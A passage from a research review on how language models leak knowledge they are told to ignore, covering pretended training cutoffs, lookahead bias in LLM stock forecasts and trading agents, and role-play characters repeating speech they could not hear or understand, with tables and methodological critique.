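Li and colleagues recommend avoiding the problem by testing only on events after every model's cutoff. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, test this way on events that are already over. They choose a past date before the outcome could have entered the model's training data or its sources, and let the model read only Reddit posts from before that date, drawn from a fixed archive.

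The archive matters because a date filter on ordinary web search lets later text through. When Zhang and colleagues gave their models search with this filter, leaked claims accounted for 17% to 19% of the influence even on questions the models could not have memorised.

### Forgetting a fact and forgetting its consequences

Forecasts show that an instruction to ignore later knowledge has failed, but not which knowledge the model used. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models that their memory ended on 31 December of a given year, then asked three sets of questions designed to separate a fact from its consequences.

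| Set | Questions | Example | Expected answer | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | Joe Biden | 82.5 |
| Semantic | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | The sound of a clock | 70.0 |
| Counterfactual | 689 | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 2020 | 19.2 |

The Olympics question does not mention COVID-19, which delayed the Games until 2021. To answer it correctly, the model has to set aside both the pandemic and its effect on the schedule. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose results are averaged here, usually gave the real date or its equivalent.

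Forecasting questions are more like the counterfactual set, because their outcomes depend on many events that the questions don't mention. A researcher who checked a pretended cutoff by asking who was president would get a falsely reassuring result.

The three success rates aren't strictly comparable. In the factual and counterfactual sets, a model succeeds if it changes its answer when the prompt includes the cutoff. In the semantic set, a program compares the model's definitions with the old and new meanings, and even a slight shift towards the old meaning counts as success. Random variation could pass that test about half the time, so the 70% success rate on the semantic set is weaker evidence than it appears.

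Reasoning models did much better on the counterfactual set. With the first of two cutoff prompts, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% of the questions and OpenAI's o3 on 47.8%, compared with 15.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.4% for GPT-4o. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, whose reasoning models had the larger gaps, because the two experiments count different things as success. On the counterfactual set, a model that remembers the Games took place in 2021 can work out that this is the forbidden answer and choose 2020, which counts as a success even though it used the later fact. A forecaster has to give the probability it would have reached without knowing the outcome, which it can't work out just by avoiding the true answer.

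### Having the model restate its cutoff

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the results by having the model write one or two short sentences before it answers. In *Self-Recall*, it states its cutoff in its own words. In *Question-Recall*, it mentions facts or events relevant to the question, with their years. The table gives strict scores on Gao and colleagues' counterfactual questions, where the model has to choose the answer that fits the cutoff, not just change its answer.

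| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B (%) | GPT-4o (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction alone | 39.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 32.6 | 25.1 | 61.2 |
| With Self-Recall | 53.2 | 64.6 | 68.4 |
| With Question-Recall | 43.6 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 58.6 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Using both raised every model's score by 9 to 20 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues think that open-ended reasoning leads the model to retrieve later facts, while a single sentence about the cutoff keeps its attention on the cutoff. Gains on the other two sets were smaller, and gpt-oss-120b's factual score fell slightly, from 80.7% to 78.8%.

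These scores aren't safe to compare with Gao and colleagues', because GPT-4o's results differ so much between the two papers. With the same instruction and the looser measure, which counts any answer other than the real one, it scores 56.7% in Asai and colleagues' test and 14.4% in Gao and colleagues'. Asai and colleagues removed questions that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff, and they offered four possible answers instead of two. Those changes may explain part of the difference.

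Some of the answer key relies on knowledge from after the cutoff. One question asks a model with a pretended cutoff of December 2009 which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. The expected answer is Morocco, which was chosen as host in 2011 and withdrew shortly before the tournament. A model that gives this answer is using later knowledge, but the test marks it correct.

Another question asks when the YouTube Partner Program began, and the model must answer as if its knowledge ended in December 2004. With Question-Recall alone, the model wrote that no notable events about the programme's launch had occurred before 2005, then correctly chose "Never launched". YouTube did not exist until 2005, so a person in 2004 would have asked what it was. As with the disclaimers in the imitation prose of 1914, the model's denial reveals later knowledge, although here the question had already supplied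 the name.

Asai and colleagues also built a test that varies the distance between the cutoff and the event. The model is asked whether a named historical event has ever occurred, with cutoffs from the year of the event back to nine years before it. The 900 events date from the thirteenth century onwards, and the model had already dated each one correctly without a cutoff. With the instruction alone, Llama 3.3 correctly denied 67.3% of events when the cutoff was in the same year and 74.9% when it was nine years earlier. Like the characters in TimeChara, it made more errors on events soon after the cutoff. Using both kinds of recall raised its average over all ten distances from 72.0% to 89.5%.

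As in CHARM, the right answer is always "No", so a model that gave that answer to every question would score 100%. Asai and colleagues did not report results with the cutoff set after the event, when the model should answer "Yes", so the improvement could come partly from a greater tendency to answer "No" whatever the cutoff. That tendency can't explain the gains on the counterfactual questions, which have varied answers. Asai and colleagues did not test their prompts on probability forecasts, so it is unknown whether restating the cutoff would narrow the gap that Li and colleagues found.

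## Market forecasts tested for recall and with altered inputs

Finance researchers often have a model read old news as an analyst would have read it on the day it was published. They give the model a dated headline about a company, and it classifies the news as good, bad or neutral for the share price. The researchers then check how the price moved afterward. If buying on the good headlines and selling on the bad ones would have made money, the model looks like a skilled analyst.

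A model that remembers how a share price moved looks as skilled as one that predicts it. In July 2020, Kodak announced a US government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with training data up to December 2023, rated the headline as good news. The model may have judged the news well, remembered the rise, which the press covered for months, or just noticed that the headline said the shares had already tripled. Trading on its rating would earn the same profit in each case, so the profit can't show which explanation is right.

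Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, deliberately produced false skill of this kind. They trained two small models on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. One model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72% and the other's from 55% to 77%. The models' accuracy fell by about a fifth on data they had not seen.

Remembering outcomes can improve market forecasts a lot because returns are hard to predict without that knowledge. When Zhang and Stadie planted outcomes in a model's training data, the highest dose improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

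The usual safeguard is to develop a strategy on earlier data and test it on later data. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems that use language models and found that a split by time was reported for 50 of them. A split stops researchers from tuning a strategy on the test period, but it doesn't stop a language model from using what it read about that period in training.

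### Asking for the outcome without the news

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured the model's recall separately from its forecast. (Gao and Li are common surnames, and neither group is the one of that name in the previous section.) In a separate call, they asked Llama whether Kodak's closing price went up or down on 29 July 2020. The prompt contained no news, and the model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". From the probabilities that the model gave to these words, they calculated its recall:

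R = P(up) + P(down)

R is close to 1 if the model would answer with a direction and close to 0 if it would answer "unknown". For Kodak, the probability of "up" was about 0.9999.

They then combined the forecasts, the recall scores and the actual returns in a regression:

Y = b₁F + b₂R + b₃(F × R) + e

Here Y is the next day's return in percent, F is the forecast (+1 for good news, 0 for neutral, −1 for bad) and e is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The full version also allows for differences between companies and between dates. A one-step change in the forecast goes with a change in the return of

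b₁ + b₃R

so b₃ measures how much more closely returns follow the forecast when recall is strong. A model that relies only on the headline has no reason to forecast better on days whose outcome it could name without the headline. If memory enters the forecast, it helps most on exactly those days, which makes b₃ positive.

Gao and colleagues derive this from a simple model of leakage, F = m + gRu. The honest forecast is m, the part of the return that nobody could have foreseen is u, and g is the model's tendency to use what it recalls. If V is the variance of m and S the variance of u, the slope of returns on forecasts is

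slope = (V + gRS) / (V + g²R²S)

The slope is 1 at every level of recall if g = 0, but it is above 1 with any recall if g is between 0 and 1.

However, the slope doesn't always rise with recall. Suppose S is nine times V and g is 0.5. The slope is then 1 with no recall, 2.08 at R = 0.5 and 1.69 at R = 1. It falls because strong memory makes the forecasts more extreme as well as more accurate. Gao and colleagues assume that the slope never falls as recall rises, and suggest checking this by comparing groups of cases with similar recall. A b₃ of zero therefore doesn't prove that a forecast is free of recall. The problem should be smaller for headlines, where the forecast can only be −1, 0 or 1.

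### Headlines and earnings calls

The headlines came from Bloomberg and covered 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. Gao and colleagues also used earnings calls from 2006 to 2020, in which executives discuss results with investors. Llama predicted each company's capital expenditure from the first 1,000 words of the call, on a five-point scale from −1 to 1. The outcome was the company's actual capital expenditure two quarters later, as a percentage of assets.

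The t-statistics in the table are estimates divided by their standard errors. Values above about 2 are unlikely to come from chance alone.

| | Headlines | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Average recall (R) | 0.414 | 0.028 |
| Effect of the forecast with no recall (b₁) | 0.141 | 0.534 |
| Coefficient on the product (b₃) | 0.162 | 0.512 |
| t-statistic for b₃ | 3.64 | 2.01 |
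| Effect of the forecast with full recall (b₁ + b₃) | 0.303 | 1.046 |

Both values of b₃ are positive. At average recall, the product adds 0.067 to the effect of a headline forecast, about a third of the total, but only 0.014 to the effect of an earnings-call forecast, less than 3% of the total. Llama rarely indicated recall of a company's investment in a given quarter, and R was above 0.5 in only 2.1% of cases. Amazon in the third quarter of 2020 was one of these cases. Llama gave "up" a probability of about 0.97, and Amazon's capital expenditure rose from 5.5% of assets to 9.0%.

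R measures whether the model will name a direction, not whether that direction is right. To check that R reflects some memory, Gao and colleagues used P(up) − P(down) on its own to predict returns. In the half of the headline data with higher recall, complete certainty of "up" was associated with a return 0.31 percentage points higher than no leaning either way. The other half showed no reliable relationship. The model therefore does remember something. But about half of the returns were gains or losses of more than 1%, so perfect memory would have produced a much larger difference, and much of what R counts as recall must be confident guessing.

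b₃ can also be positive without leakage. Average recall for headlines peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely. If good and bad news moves prices more in such a year, the same forecast will go with a larger price move on high-recall days, even for an analyst who remembers nothing. The proof rules this out by assuming that the size of the surprises doesn't depend on recall.

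### The check after the training cutoff

Llama can't have memorised outcomes from after December 2023, so recall should disappear for those outcomes, and the extra effect should disappear along with it. Recall did disappear, as R stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 headline queries about 2024. The coefficient b₃ was no longer statistically significant for headlines (t = 1.06) or earnings calls (t = 1.35), and Gao and colleagues conclude that the earlier effect came from memory.

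This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a regression can provide very little information about the effect of recall when recall hardly varies. A fairer comparison, which the published figures allow, uses the increase in a forecast's effect when R rises by one standard deviation.

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| Earnings calls | 0.065 | 0.091 |

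By this measure, the estimates lost significance because they became much less precise, with only 7,568 headlines and 6,744 earnings calls, not because they shrank towards zero. A standard deviation of R after the cutoff is at most a few millionths, far too little to count as memory. But the check can't rule out that these tiny differences track something else, such as a company's prominence, which could affect how strongly its price reacts to news.

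In the earnings-call data from after the cutoff, P(up) − P(down) still predicted investment, with a t-statistic of 2.98, although the model had nothing to recall. For this period, Gao and colleagues compared companies within an industry instead of comparing each company with its own past. The result may therefore arise because the model gives "up" a very slightly higher probability for companies that always invest heavily.

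The headline forecasts worked better in 2024 than before. A one-step change in the forecast went with a return 0.436 percentage points higher, up from 0.209 in the earlier period. Anyone looking only for a drop in performance at the cutoff, as in the comparison of simulated and true ignorance, would have found no sign of leakage.

The recall test needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible first words of its answer, which open models and some commercial services provide. Without them, a researcher can get a coarser measure by asking the same question many times with some randomness and counting the answers. Gao and colleagues ran both applications only on Llama, so their figures can't be used to estimate how much newer models leak.

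### Changing the news

*Profit Mirage* takes a different approach. A researcher can't edit a share price out of a model's weights, but can edit the evidence that the model reads. If the evidence now points the other way and the forecast stays with what really happened, memory is a possible reason. (When the hidden fact is in the prompt, a researcher can swap the fact itself, as the next section describes.)

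One scenario is about the chip company Nvidia, which reported its quarterly results on 25 May 2022.

| Item | Real news | Altered news |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $8.29 billion, up 46% in a year | $7.64 billion, below expectations |
| Data-centre revenue | $3.75 billion, up 83% | $3.05 billion, below expectations |
| Gaming revenue | $3.62 billion, up 31% | $2.95 billion, with supply problems |
| Company's forecast for the next quarter | $8.10 billion | $7.50 billion, cautious |

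The altered version keeps the same price history and technical indicators. Suppose a trading agent says "buy" after reading the real news. If it is using the news, the altered version should move it to "hold" or "sell", or at least make it less confident. If it says "buy" again with equal confidence, the test counts that as a sign that it is relying on memory. The paper reports only averages over many scenarios, not any agent's answers to this one.

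Li and colleagues tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. They tested the agents on ten large US companies, using 30 dates for each between January 2022 and June 2023. In some tests they changed the news, and in others they replaced the price history or changed technical indicators or measures such as the price-to-earnings ratio.

GPT-4o certainly had relevant memories. On a set of 2,000 questions about the same period, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 averaged between 85% and 93%, depending on the type of question. Asked for Microsoft's highest price on 8 November 2022, GPT-4o said $243.90, and the true figure was $243.74. (The scoring gave half a point for any price within 3%, so remembering the rough level for that week would often earn some credit.)

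The paper uses three measures. *Prediction consistency* is the share of predictions that stayed the same after the alteration. *Confidence invariance* is 1 minus the average change in confidence among those unchanged predictions. The *input dependency score* compares the agent's probabilities before (p) and after (q) by averaging

D = Σ p log(p / q)

over the scenarios, with the sum running over the possible predictions. It is 0 if nothing changes. An agent that lowered its probability of a rise from 70% to 33% would score about 0.28, using natural logarithms.

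| Agent | Prediction consistency (%) | Confidence invariance | Input dependency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 82.1 | 0.874 | 0.277 |
| QuantAgent | 77.9 | 0.836 | 0.294 |
| FinAgent | 72.5 | 0.778 | 0.360 |
| FinCON | 71.4 | 0.752 | 0.361 |
| TradingAgents | 69.0 | 0.702 | 0.384 |

The measures count every unchanged prediction, right or wrong, so they don't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that the agents mostly recite memorised patterns. An agent that always answered "hold" would score 100% for consistency without remembering anything. Unchanged predictions would be evidence of memory only if they matched actual outcomes more often than the predictions of an agent without that memory could.

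The experiment also has no baseline, since all the altered scenarios date from before GPT-4o's cutoff. If FinMem also kept 75% of its predictions on altered news from 2024, which it can't have memorised, then memory could explain only about 7 percentage points of the 82% it kept in this experiment.

### Other reasons a forecast may not move

An agent may keep its forecast because it gives the altered input little weight. In a scenario about Apple in January 2023, the technology sector's gain of 4.2% becomes a loss of 2.8%, while Apple's own figures stay the same. An analyst who relies mainly on Apple's figures could reasonably make the same forecast both times.

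The altered scenario may also be unconvincing. In a scenario about Tesla in October 2022, Li and colleagues reversed a five-day rise in the share price and adjusted the technical indicators, supposedly to make them more pessimistic. But one momentum indicator went from "oversold" to neutral, and another improved from −18.26 to −0.93. An agent that weighed all the changes might have no clear reason to change its forecast.

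A strong prior belief is harder to separate from memory. A model may predict that Nvidia will do well whatever one quarter's results look like. The agent can legitimately use that belief if it comes from what people knew by May 2022, but it is leakage if it comes from Nvidia's huge gains in 2023, even if the model can't recall anything about the share price in May 2022.

The recall query could help distinguish memory of outcomes from a general belief about Nvidia. If memory is the cause, forecasts should stay unchanged when the inputs are altered more often on dates where the model confidently recalls the outcome, and that pattern should be absent after the training cutoff. A general belief would keep forecasts unchanged whether or not the model recalls the outcome.

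Low consistency doesn't prove good judgement either. An agent that picked "buy", "sell" or "hold" at random would keep about a third of its decisions after the inputs changed. Li and colleagues' own system, FactFin, has the model write a trading program instead of making each decision itself. It kept between 24% and 34% of its decisions, while every other system they tested kept at least 64%. However, FactFin chooses its programs partly by how well they do on these same three measures.

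### Returns before and after the cutoff

Li and colleagues compared the agents' profits before and after the cutoff. The agents traded companies in the Nasdaq-100 index during the second and third quarters of 2021 and again during the second half of 2024. The market rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second. The agents' total returns were lower in the later period, by between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem). Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above a risk-free rate by its volatility, fell by between 51% and 62%.

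Losing memorised outcomes could cause a fall like that, but so could other things. The two periods may have differed in ways that the overall rise doesn't show, and there is only one result per agent for each period. Developers also tend to publish designs that did well on the data they had, and such designs usually do worse on new data, whether or not they use a language model.

The paper's own figures contradict its claim that the later returns fell to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a longer test from July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents beat buying and holding on all six assets. On Nvidia, it returned 59%, compared with 28% for holding the shares. Those returns can't come from memorised outcomes, since the whole test falls after GPT-4o's cutoff.

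### Tracing a stock ranking to its claims

The recall test and the altered inputs say little about which remembered facts matter. Zhang and colleagues address this with the claim-by-claim audit described in the previous section. Their score is

leaked influence = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where φᵢ is the influence of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim became public after the pretended cutoff and 0 otherwise. Suppose a ranking of airline shares as of December 2019 rests on a claim about the 2020 lockdowns, with an influence of 0.3, and on two claims about the airlines' debts, with influences of 0.1 each. The leaked influence is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

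The stock-ranking task from the previous section shows how much this depends on the model's sources. Qwen ranked 100 groups of five shares. Random rankings would have an average score of 0.5.

| Method | Leaked influence (%) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff stated in the prompt | 26.0 | 0.704 |
| With self-review | 10.3 | 0.602 |
| With web search filtered by date | 73.3 | 0.724 |
| With filtered search and a check on every claim | 12.2 | 0.613 |

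The last method, TimeSPEC, discards claims that fail the date check and builds the final ranking from the rest. Zhang and colleagues say its score is what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic, but they had no such analyst to compare it with. If the 100 groups were independent, random rankings would almost always average between about 0.45 and 0.55, so 0.613 is well above chance.

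Some of that advantage may be legitimate, since a company's debts in 2019 could help predict how it would cope with a crisis. But memory may also contribute, because a model trained on text about which shares fell can select true claims from 2019 that favour the right ranking, and all of those claims would pass the date check.

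## Changing the fact that a character cannot perceive

If a prompt contains a fact that the character cannot perceive, a researcher can change only that fact and see whether the persona's reply changes. Zhang ran this test on 480 short scenes like the one about the mirror in the warehouse. The test doesn't work for a fact the model remembers, such as a share price, because the researcher can't change it.

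Games and simulations create this situation all the time, because the program gives the model a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks.

### Scenes and their twins

The first study has 96 basic scenes, each written in three languages, for a total of 288. In each, a character from a role-playing game is present when someone says where an object is. The speech is either in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, none of which the character knows, or in English but marked as inaudible in the record. A companion who missed the speech then asks about it. Zhang left out foreign words that look or sound like their English equivalents, since an English speaker might understand a Spanish word like "hospital".

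The second study has 192 scenes and adds actions that the character can't see and private messages that it can't read. Half of the scenes are about invented people in invented communities, so a model can't have read about them.

Every scene has a counterfactual twin. In one scene, a volunteer called Mira Sen is nearby when Alex says that the glove is in the church. In the twin, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. Both records state that Mira can't hear him. When the companion asked what she had found out, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, answered as Mira that she had heard Alex mention the glove in the church, though he wasn't speaking to her. In the twin, it named the broom and the stairwell. The model always chose its most probable next word, so the difference can't be due to chance and must come from Alex's words, which Mira couldn't hear.

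### Why guesses cancel

Each reply gets a score

D = T − F

where T is 1 if the reply names the object or place hidden in its own scene, and F is 1 if it names the object or place from the twin. Otherwise they are 0. The average of D over both versions of all the scenes is the *net use*, given in percentage points.

Suppose a model answers ten times in each version of Mira's scene. In six of every ten answers, it uses what Alex said. In the other four, it ignores Alex and guesses the church, because things in stories are often found in churches.

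| Version | Replies | Name their own scene's fact | Name the twin's fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glove in the church | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Broom in the stairwell | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Both | 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) |

Counting only the replies that name the right fact would give a leakage rate of 80%. Net use is 80 − 20 = 60 points, the share of replies that used the sentence. The subtraction removes the four lucky guesses in the first version because the same four guesses appear in the second. This works for any guess that doesn't depend on the hidden fact, however common it is.

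When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3% of replies named the hidden object or place. There was therefore very little guessing to subtract, and net use in these scenes is close to the raw rate at which characters name the fact.

### Checking the model, the controls and the scorer

Net use doesn't show why a model did or didn't reveal a secret, so Zhang ran two more checks in separate calls. One is the request to translate the foreign sentence, which Zhang calls the *translation probe*. Zhang first tested 11 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with at most 40 billion parameters each. Every model translated both the object and the place at least 85% of the time in every language.

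In the *state probe*, the model gets the same record and must say, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. A model that gets this wrong has misread the scene, which is a different fault from recognizing the limits of what the character can perceive and ignoring them. In the second study, the state probe also covered versions where the character does perceive the event, so a model that always answered "No" would be right only half the time. CHARM's recognition questions don't guard against a model that always gives the same answer.

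The permitted-use control also has a version for hearing, in which the record marks the English speech as audible.

The scorer agreed closely with human readers on two samples. Someone who was not an author read 150 replies, and an author read another 640. Each reader saw the reply and the two possible facts but did not know which fact was in the scene. The few disagreements in the first sample were over borderline phrases, such as "the lot" for a parking lot, and human scoring changed net use by at most 2.8 points in any condition. Each reply had only one reader, so agreement between people is unknown, but the task is much easier than judging whether a sentence suits 1914.

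### What the open-weight models did

When the record only listed the character's languages, average net use was 66.7 points for speech in a language the character didn't know. It was 72.2 points for English speech marked as inaudible. Every model was above 45 points on both. When asked about speech its character couldn't hear, Google's Gemma-4-31B answered, "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer."

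These figures count replies that give either the object or the place. Counting only replies that give both lowers the figures to 47.8 and 54.5 points, so around half the replies still passed on the whole secret.

Misreading the record explains little of the language result. Ten of the 11 models answered the state probe correctly in at least 87% of scenes, and net use was 68.4 points in the scenes they got right. The exception was GLM-4.7-Flash, which answered that the character understood the speech in all 288 scenes, so its leaks on this boundary come from misreading the scene. Two more models often misread the record when the speech was unheard. Phi-4 answered correctly in only 34% of those scenes and Nemotron-3-Nano in 54%, so the 72.2 figure for unheard speech partly reflects their mistakes.

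Han and colleagues found the same gap between stating a boundary and keeping to it in CHARM, with facts stored in the weights. Sometimes a character states the boundary and breaks it in the same reply. One character mentioned an envelope, said that it couldn't understand a word, and then added, "Something about the parking lot, though."

Net use also depended on what the companion asked. For speech in an unknown language, it was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the people had said, 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next. Half the leakage in a game could therefore come from questions that don't ask for the secret.

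A designer might try to solve the problem by stating the boundary more clearly. The table gives average net use for each way of stating it. Three of the figures come from subtracting the published differences.

| Boundary | How the prompt states it | Net use (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A list of the languages the character speaks | 66.7 |
| Language | A mark on the speech saying that the character did not understand it | 45.1 |
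| Language | The list, plus a sentence saying that the character does not speak the language | 34.0 |
| Hearing | A mark on the speech saying that it was not audible | 72.2 |
| Hearing | A description of the scene in which the character cannot hear | 46.4 |

Clearer statements help, but six of the models were still between 39 and 69 points when a plain sentence told them that the character didn't speak the language. The table also shows that whether hearing or language is the harder boundary depends on how the limit is stated, so 66.7 and 72.2 don't establish that hearing is slightly harder. When the speech is marked in both cases, unheard speech leaks 27.1 points more than speech in a language the character doesn't know. When the scene describes the hearing problem in words and the record only lists the languages, unheard speech leaks 20.3 points less.

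Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 13.9 points in a model with 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 in one with 9 billion. The smallest models may simply be worse at using information in their input, as with the early GPT models whose simulated people did not show hyper-accuracy.

### Is role-play the cause?

The leak hardly depends on role-play. Zhang also asked models to write the character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character. On the question about what people had said, net use was then 76 points for language and 81 for hearing, compared with 82 and 87 in role-play.

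*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in models that were only answering questions about a character. In one of its 1,147 stories, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy. Models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 were more than 95% accurate at recognising that people like Mary didn't know about the problem. Their accuracy was at least 30 percentage points lower when predicting what those people would do, such as whether Mary would pay for the chips or report the mould.

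Zhang suggests that fiction in the training data is the cause. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things that the characters fail to notice, so a model has learned to continue a scene using everything described in it. The results for author and character fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that just answers the companion's question with whatever is in its prompt. Examining the models' internal activations might help to distinguish the two explanations, but Zhang didn't do this.

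### Searching in the right place

A character can use a secret without mentioning it, for instance by walking straight to the church. To detect this unstated leakage, Zhang had four of the models choose between two places to search, A and B, and compared how often they chose A when the hidden fact pointed to A and when it pointed to B:

change = share choosing A when the fact is A − share choosing A when the fact is B

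As before, comparing the two versions cancels out the character's preferences. This matters more here because half of all guesses would be right by luck. If a character prefers churches and picks the church 70% of the time in both versions, the change is zero. If the model used the fact to avoid the right place, the change would be negative.

The table lists these changes beside the net use in what characters said. The net-use figures cover all 11 models in the 96 scenes with invented characters.

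| Hidden event | What the character can still observe | Net use in speech, 11 models (points) | Change in search choice, four models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech it cannot hear | Nothing | 74.7 | 63.3 |
| Speech in an unknown language | Someone speaks, and in which language | 35.6 | 54.7 |
| An action it cannot see | Someone seems to put something away | 60.6 | 49.2 |
| A private message | Someone sends a message | 72.0 | 55.5 |

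All four kinds of hidden fact influenced where the characters looked. The two columns cover different sets of models, so the second row exaggerates the difference between what characters said and where they searched. When the hidden fact was spoken in a language the characters didn't know, the four models in the search test had a net use of 47.2 points in what the characters said, not far below the 54.7 in their searches. Someone who read only what those characters said would still have missed some of the effect.

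The search test is the part of Zhang's design closest to the case of Harry Potter watching Professor Quirrell, where the persona never says what it shouldn't know. The test uses only 32 scenes and four models, none from the strongest group, but the result doesn't depend on which place the prompt lists first.

The same four models still used the secrets after four rounds of unrelated conversation, with the original event still in the prompt. Their net use was between 51 and 71 points. For speech in an unknown language, net use rose from 42.6 points to 58.2.

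### Proprietary models

Current models can keep to the boundary. Zhang ran six proprietary models, available only through their developers' services, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger open-weight model. The proprietary models used the lowest reasoning setting each service allowed.

| Model | Languages listed | Speech marked "not understood" | Language stated in a sentence | Speech marked "not audible" | Permitted use (%) |
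|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 43.4 | 21.2 | 78.3 | 93.8 |

The first four columns of figures give net use in points. Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked. The last column shows that all of them used the information in about 99% of replies when the character could understand it, so they were not refusing to discuss everything they overheard. They also translated the hidden words correctly in at least 92% of cases, so a failure to understand the words does not explain the low leakage.

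These models answered only the question about what was said. The open-weight models averaged 82 points for language and 87 for hearing on that question, so comparing these models' results with the overall averages of 66.7 and 72.2 would understate the difference.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the exception, reaching 26.0 points when the record listed the character's languages and 35.8 when a mark indicated that the character hadn't understood. With high reasoning effort, the result for listed languages fell to 3.0, and permitted use remained at 100%. Zhang didn't repeat the test using the mark with more reasoning.

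Reasoning may not fix the problem in general. With reasoning turned on in seven open-weight models, net use rose by only 0.8 points for unknown languages and fell by 8.5 points for unheard speech. Almost all of that fall came from Qwen3.8-27B, which dropped from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on languages, going from 63 to 89. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, then gave the wallet's location in its reply.

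### A pass in one format may not carry over

Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the first study and at no more than 4 in the second. The boundary was the same in both, so Zhang looked for the cause of the difference in the prompts. The prompts differed in their general instructions, the description of the character, the layout of the scene data, and the wording of the companion's question. Zhang started with the second study's prompts and swapped in the first study's version of each feature, one at a time and then all together.

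The table shows net use of unheard speech, in points. It leaves out the swap of the general instructions, which had the least effect on the open-weight models listed.

| Model | Second study's prompt | New layout | New description | New question | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 62 | 1 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 19 | 68 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 87 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
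| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 9.4 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not run | 21.4 |

Changing only the layout of the scene data took Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points (61 in the paper's chart), though both layouts include the fact that the character can't hear. The feature that mattered was the description of the character for Qwen3.8-27B and mainly the question for Falcon-H1-34B, so a developer who found the harmful feature for one model would have learned little about the others.

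The effect replicated on 96 new scenes, but its size varied with the prompt layout. For Gemma-4-31B, switching only the layout changed the effect from 0 to 96 points. A leakage rate therefore describes a model combined with a prompt format. If Zhang had tested Gemma-4-31B only with the second study's prompts, the model would have looked as safe as the best proprietary models.

Small changes in formatting have affected results in other kinds of test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models go wrong, cites earlier work in which they moved one Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. According to the survey, rerunning the same template shows only that a computation is repeatable. Testing whether a result is robust requires changing the wording, the order of the answers or the preceding conversation.

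The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point with the original prompt and all four swaps. That is better evidence than a pass in one format, though it covers only two formats and one kind of boundary. For speech that the character could hear, no open-weight model's rate of permitted use fell below 69% with any of the prompts, so the swaps didn't simply make the characters more or less talkative.

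### Taking the fact away

To remedy this, Zhang builds the prompt from what the character can perceive. A program replaces each hidden event with whatever part of it the character can still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." In the scenes with invented characters, this *character view* lowered the 11 models' average net use from 60.7 points to zero and raised permitted use by 0.6 points.

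Removing the sentence that states the secret also checks the measure. Net use would have stayed above zero if the scorer had been counting words that the companion's question suggested, or if the scenes had given the answer away in some other way. Instead, net use went to zero, and the search choices stopped following the hidden fact, with changes of at most 0.8 points. The check does not measure restraint, because a model that never receives the secret has nothing to hold back.

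Zhang compared the character view with three other remedies on six models. The figures here are averages over the four kinds of hidden event.

| Method | Net use (points) | Permitted use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 48 | 89 |
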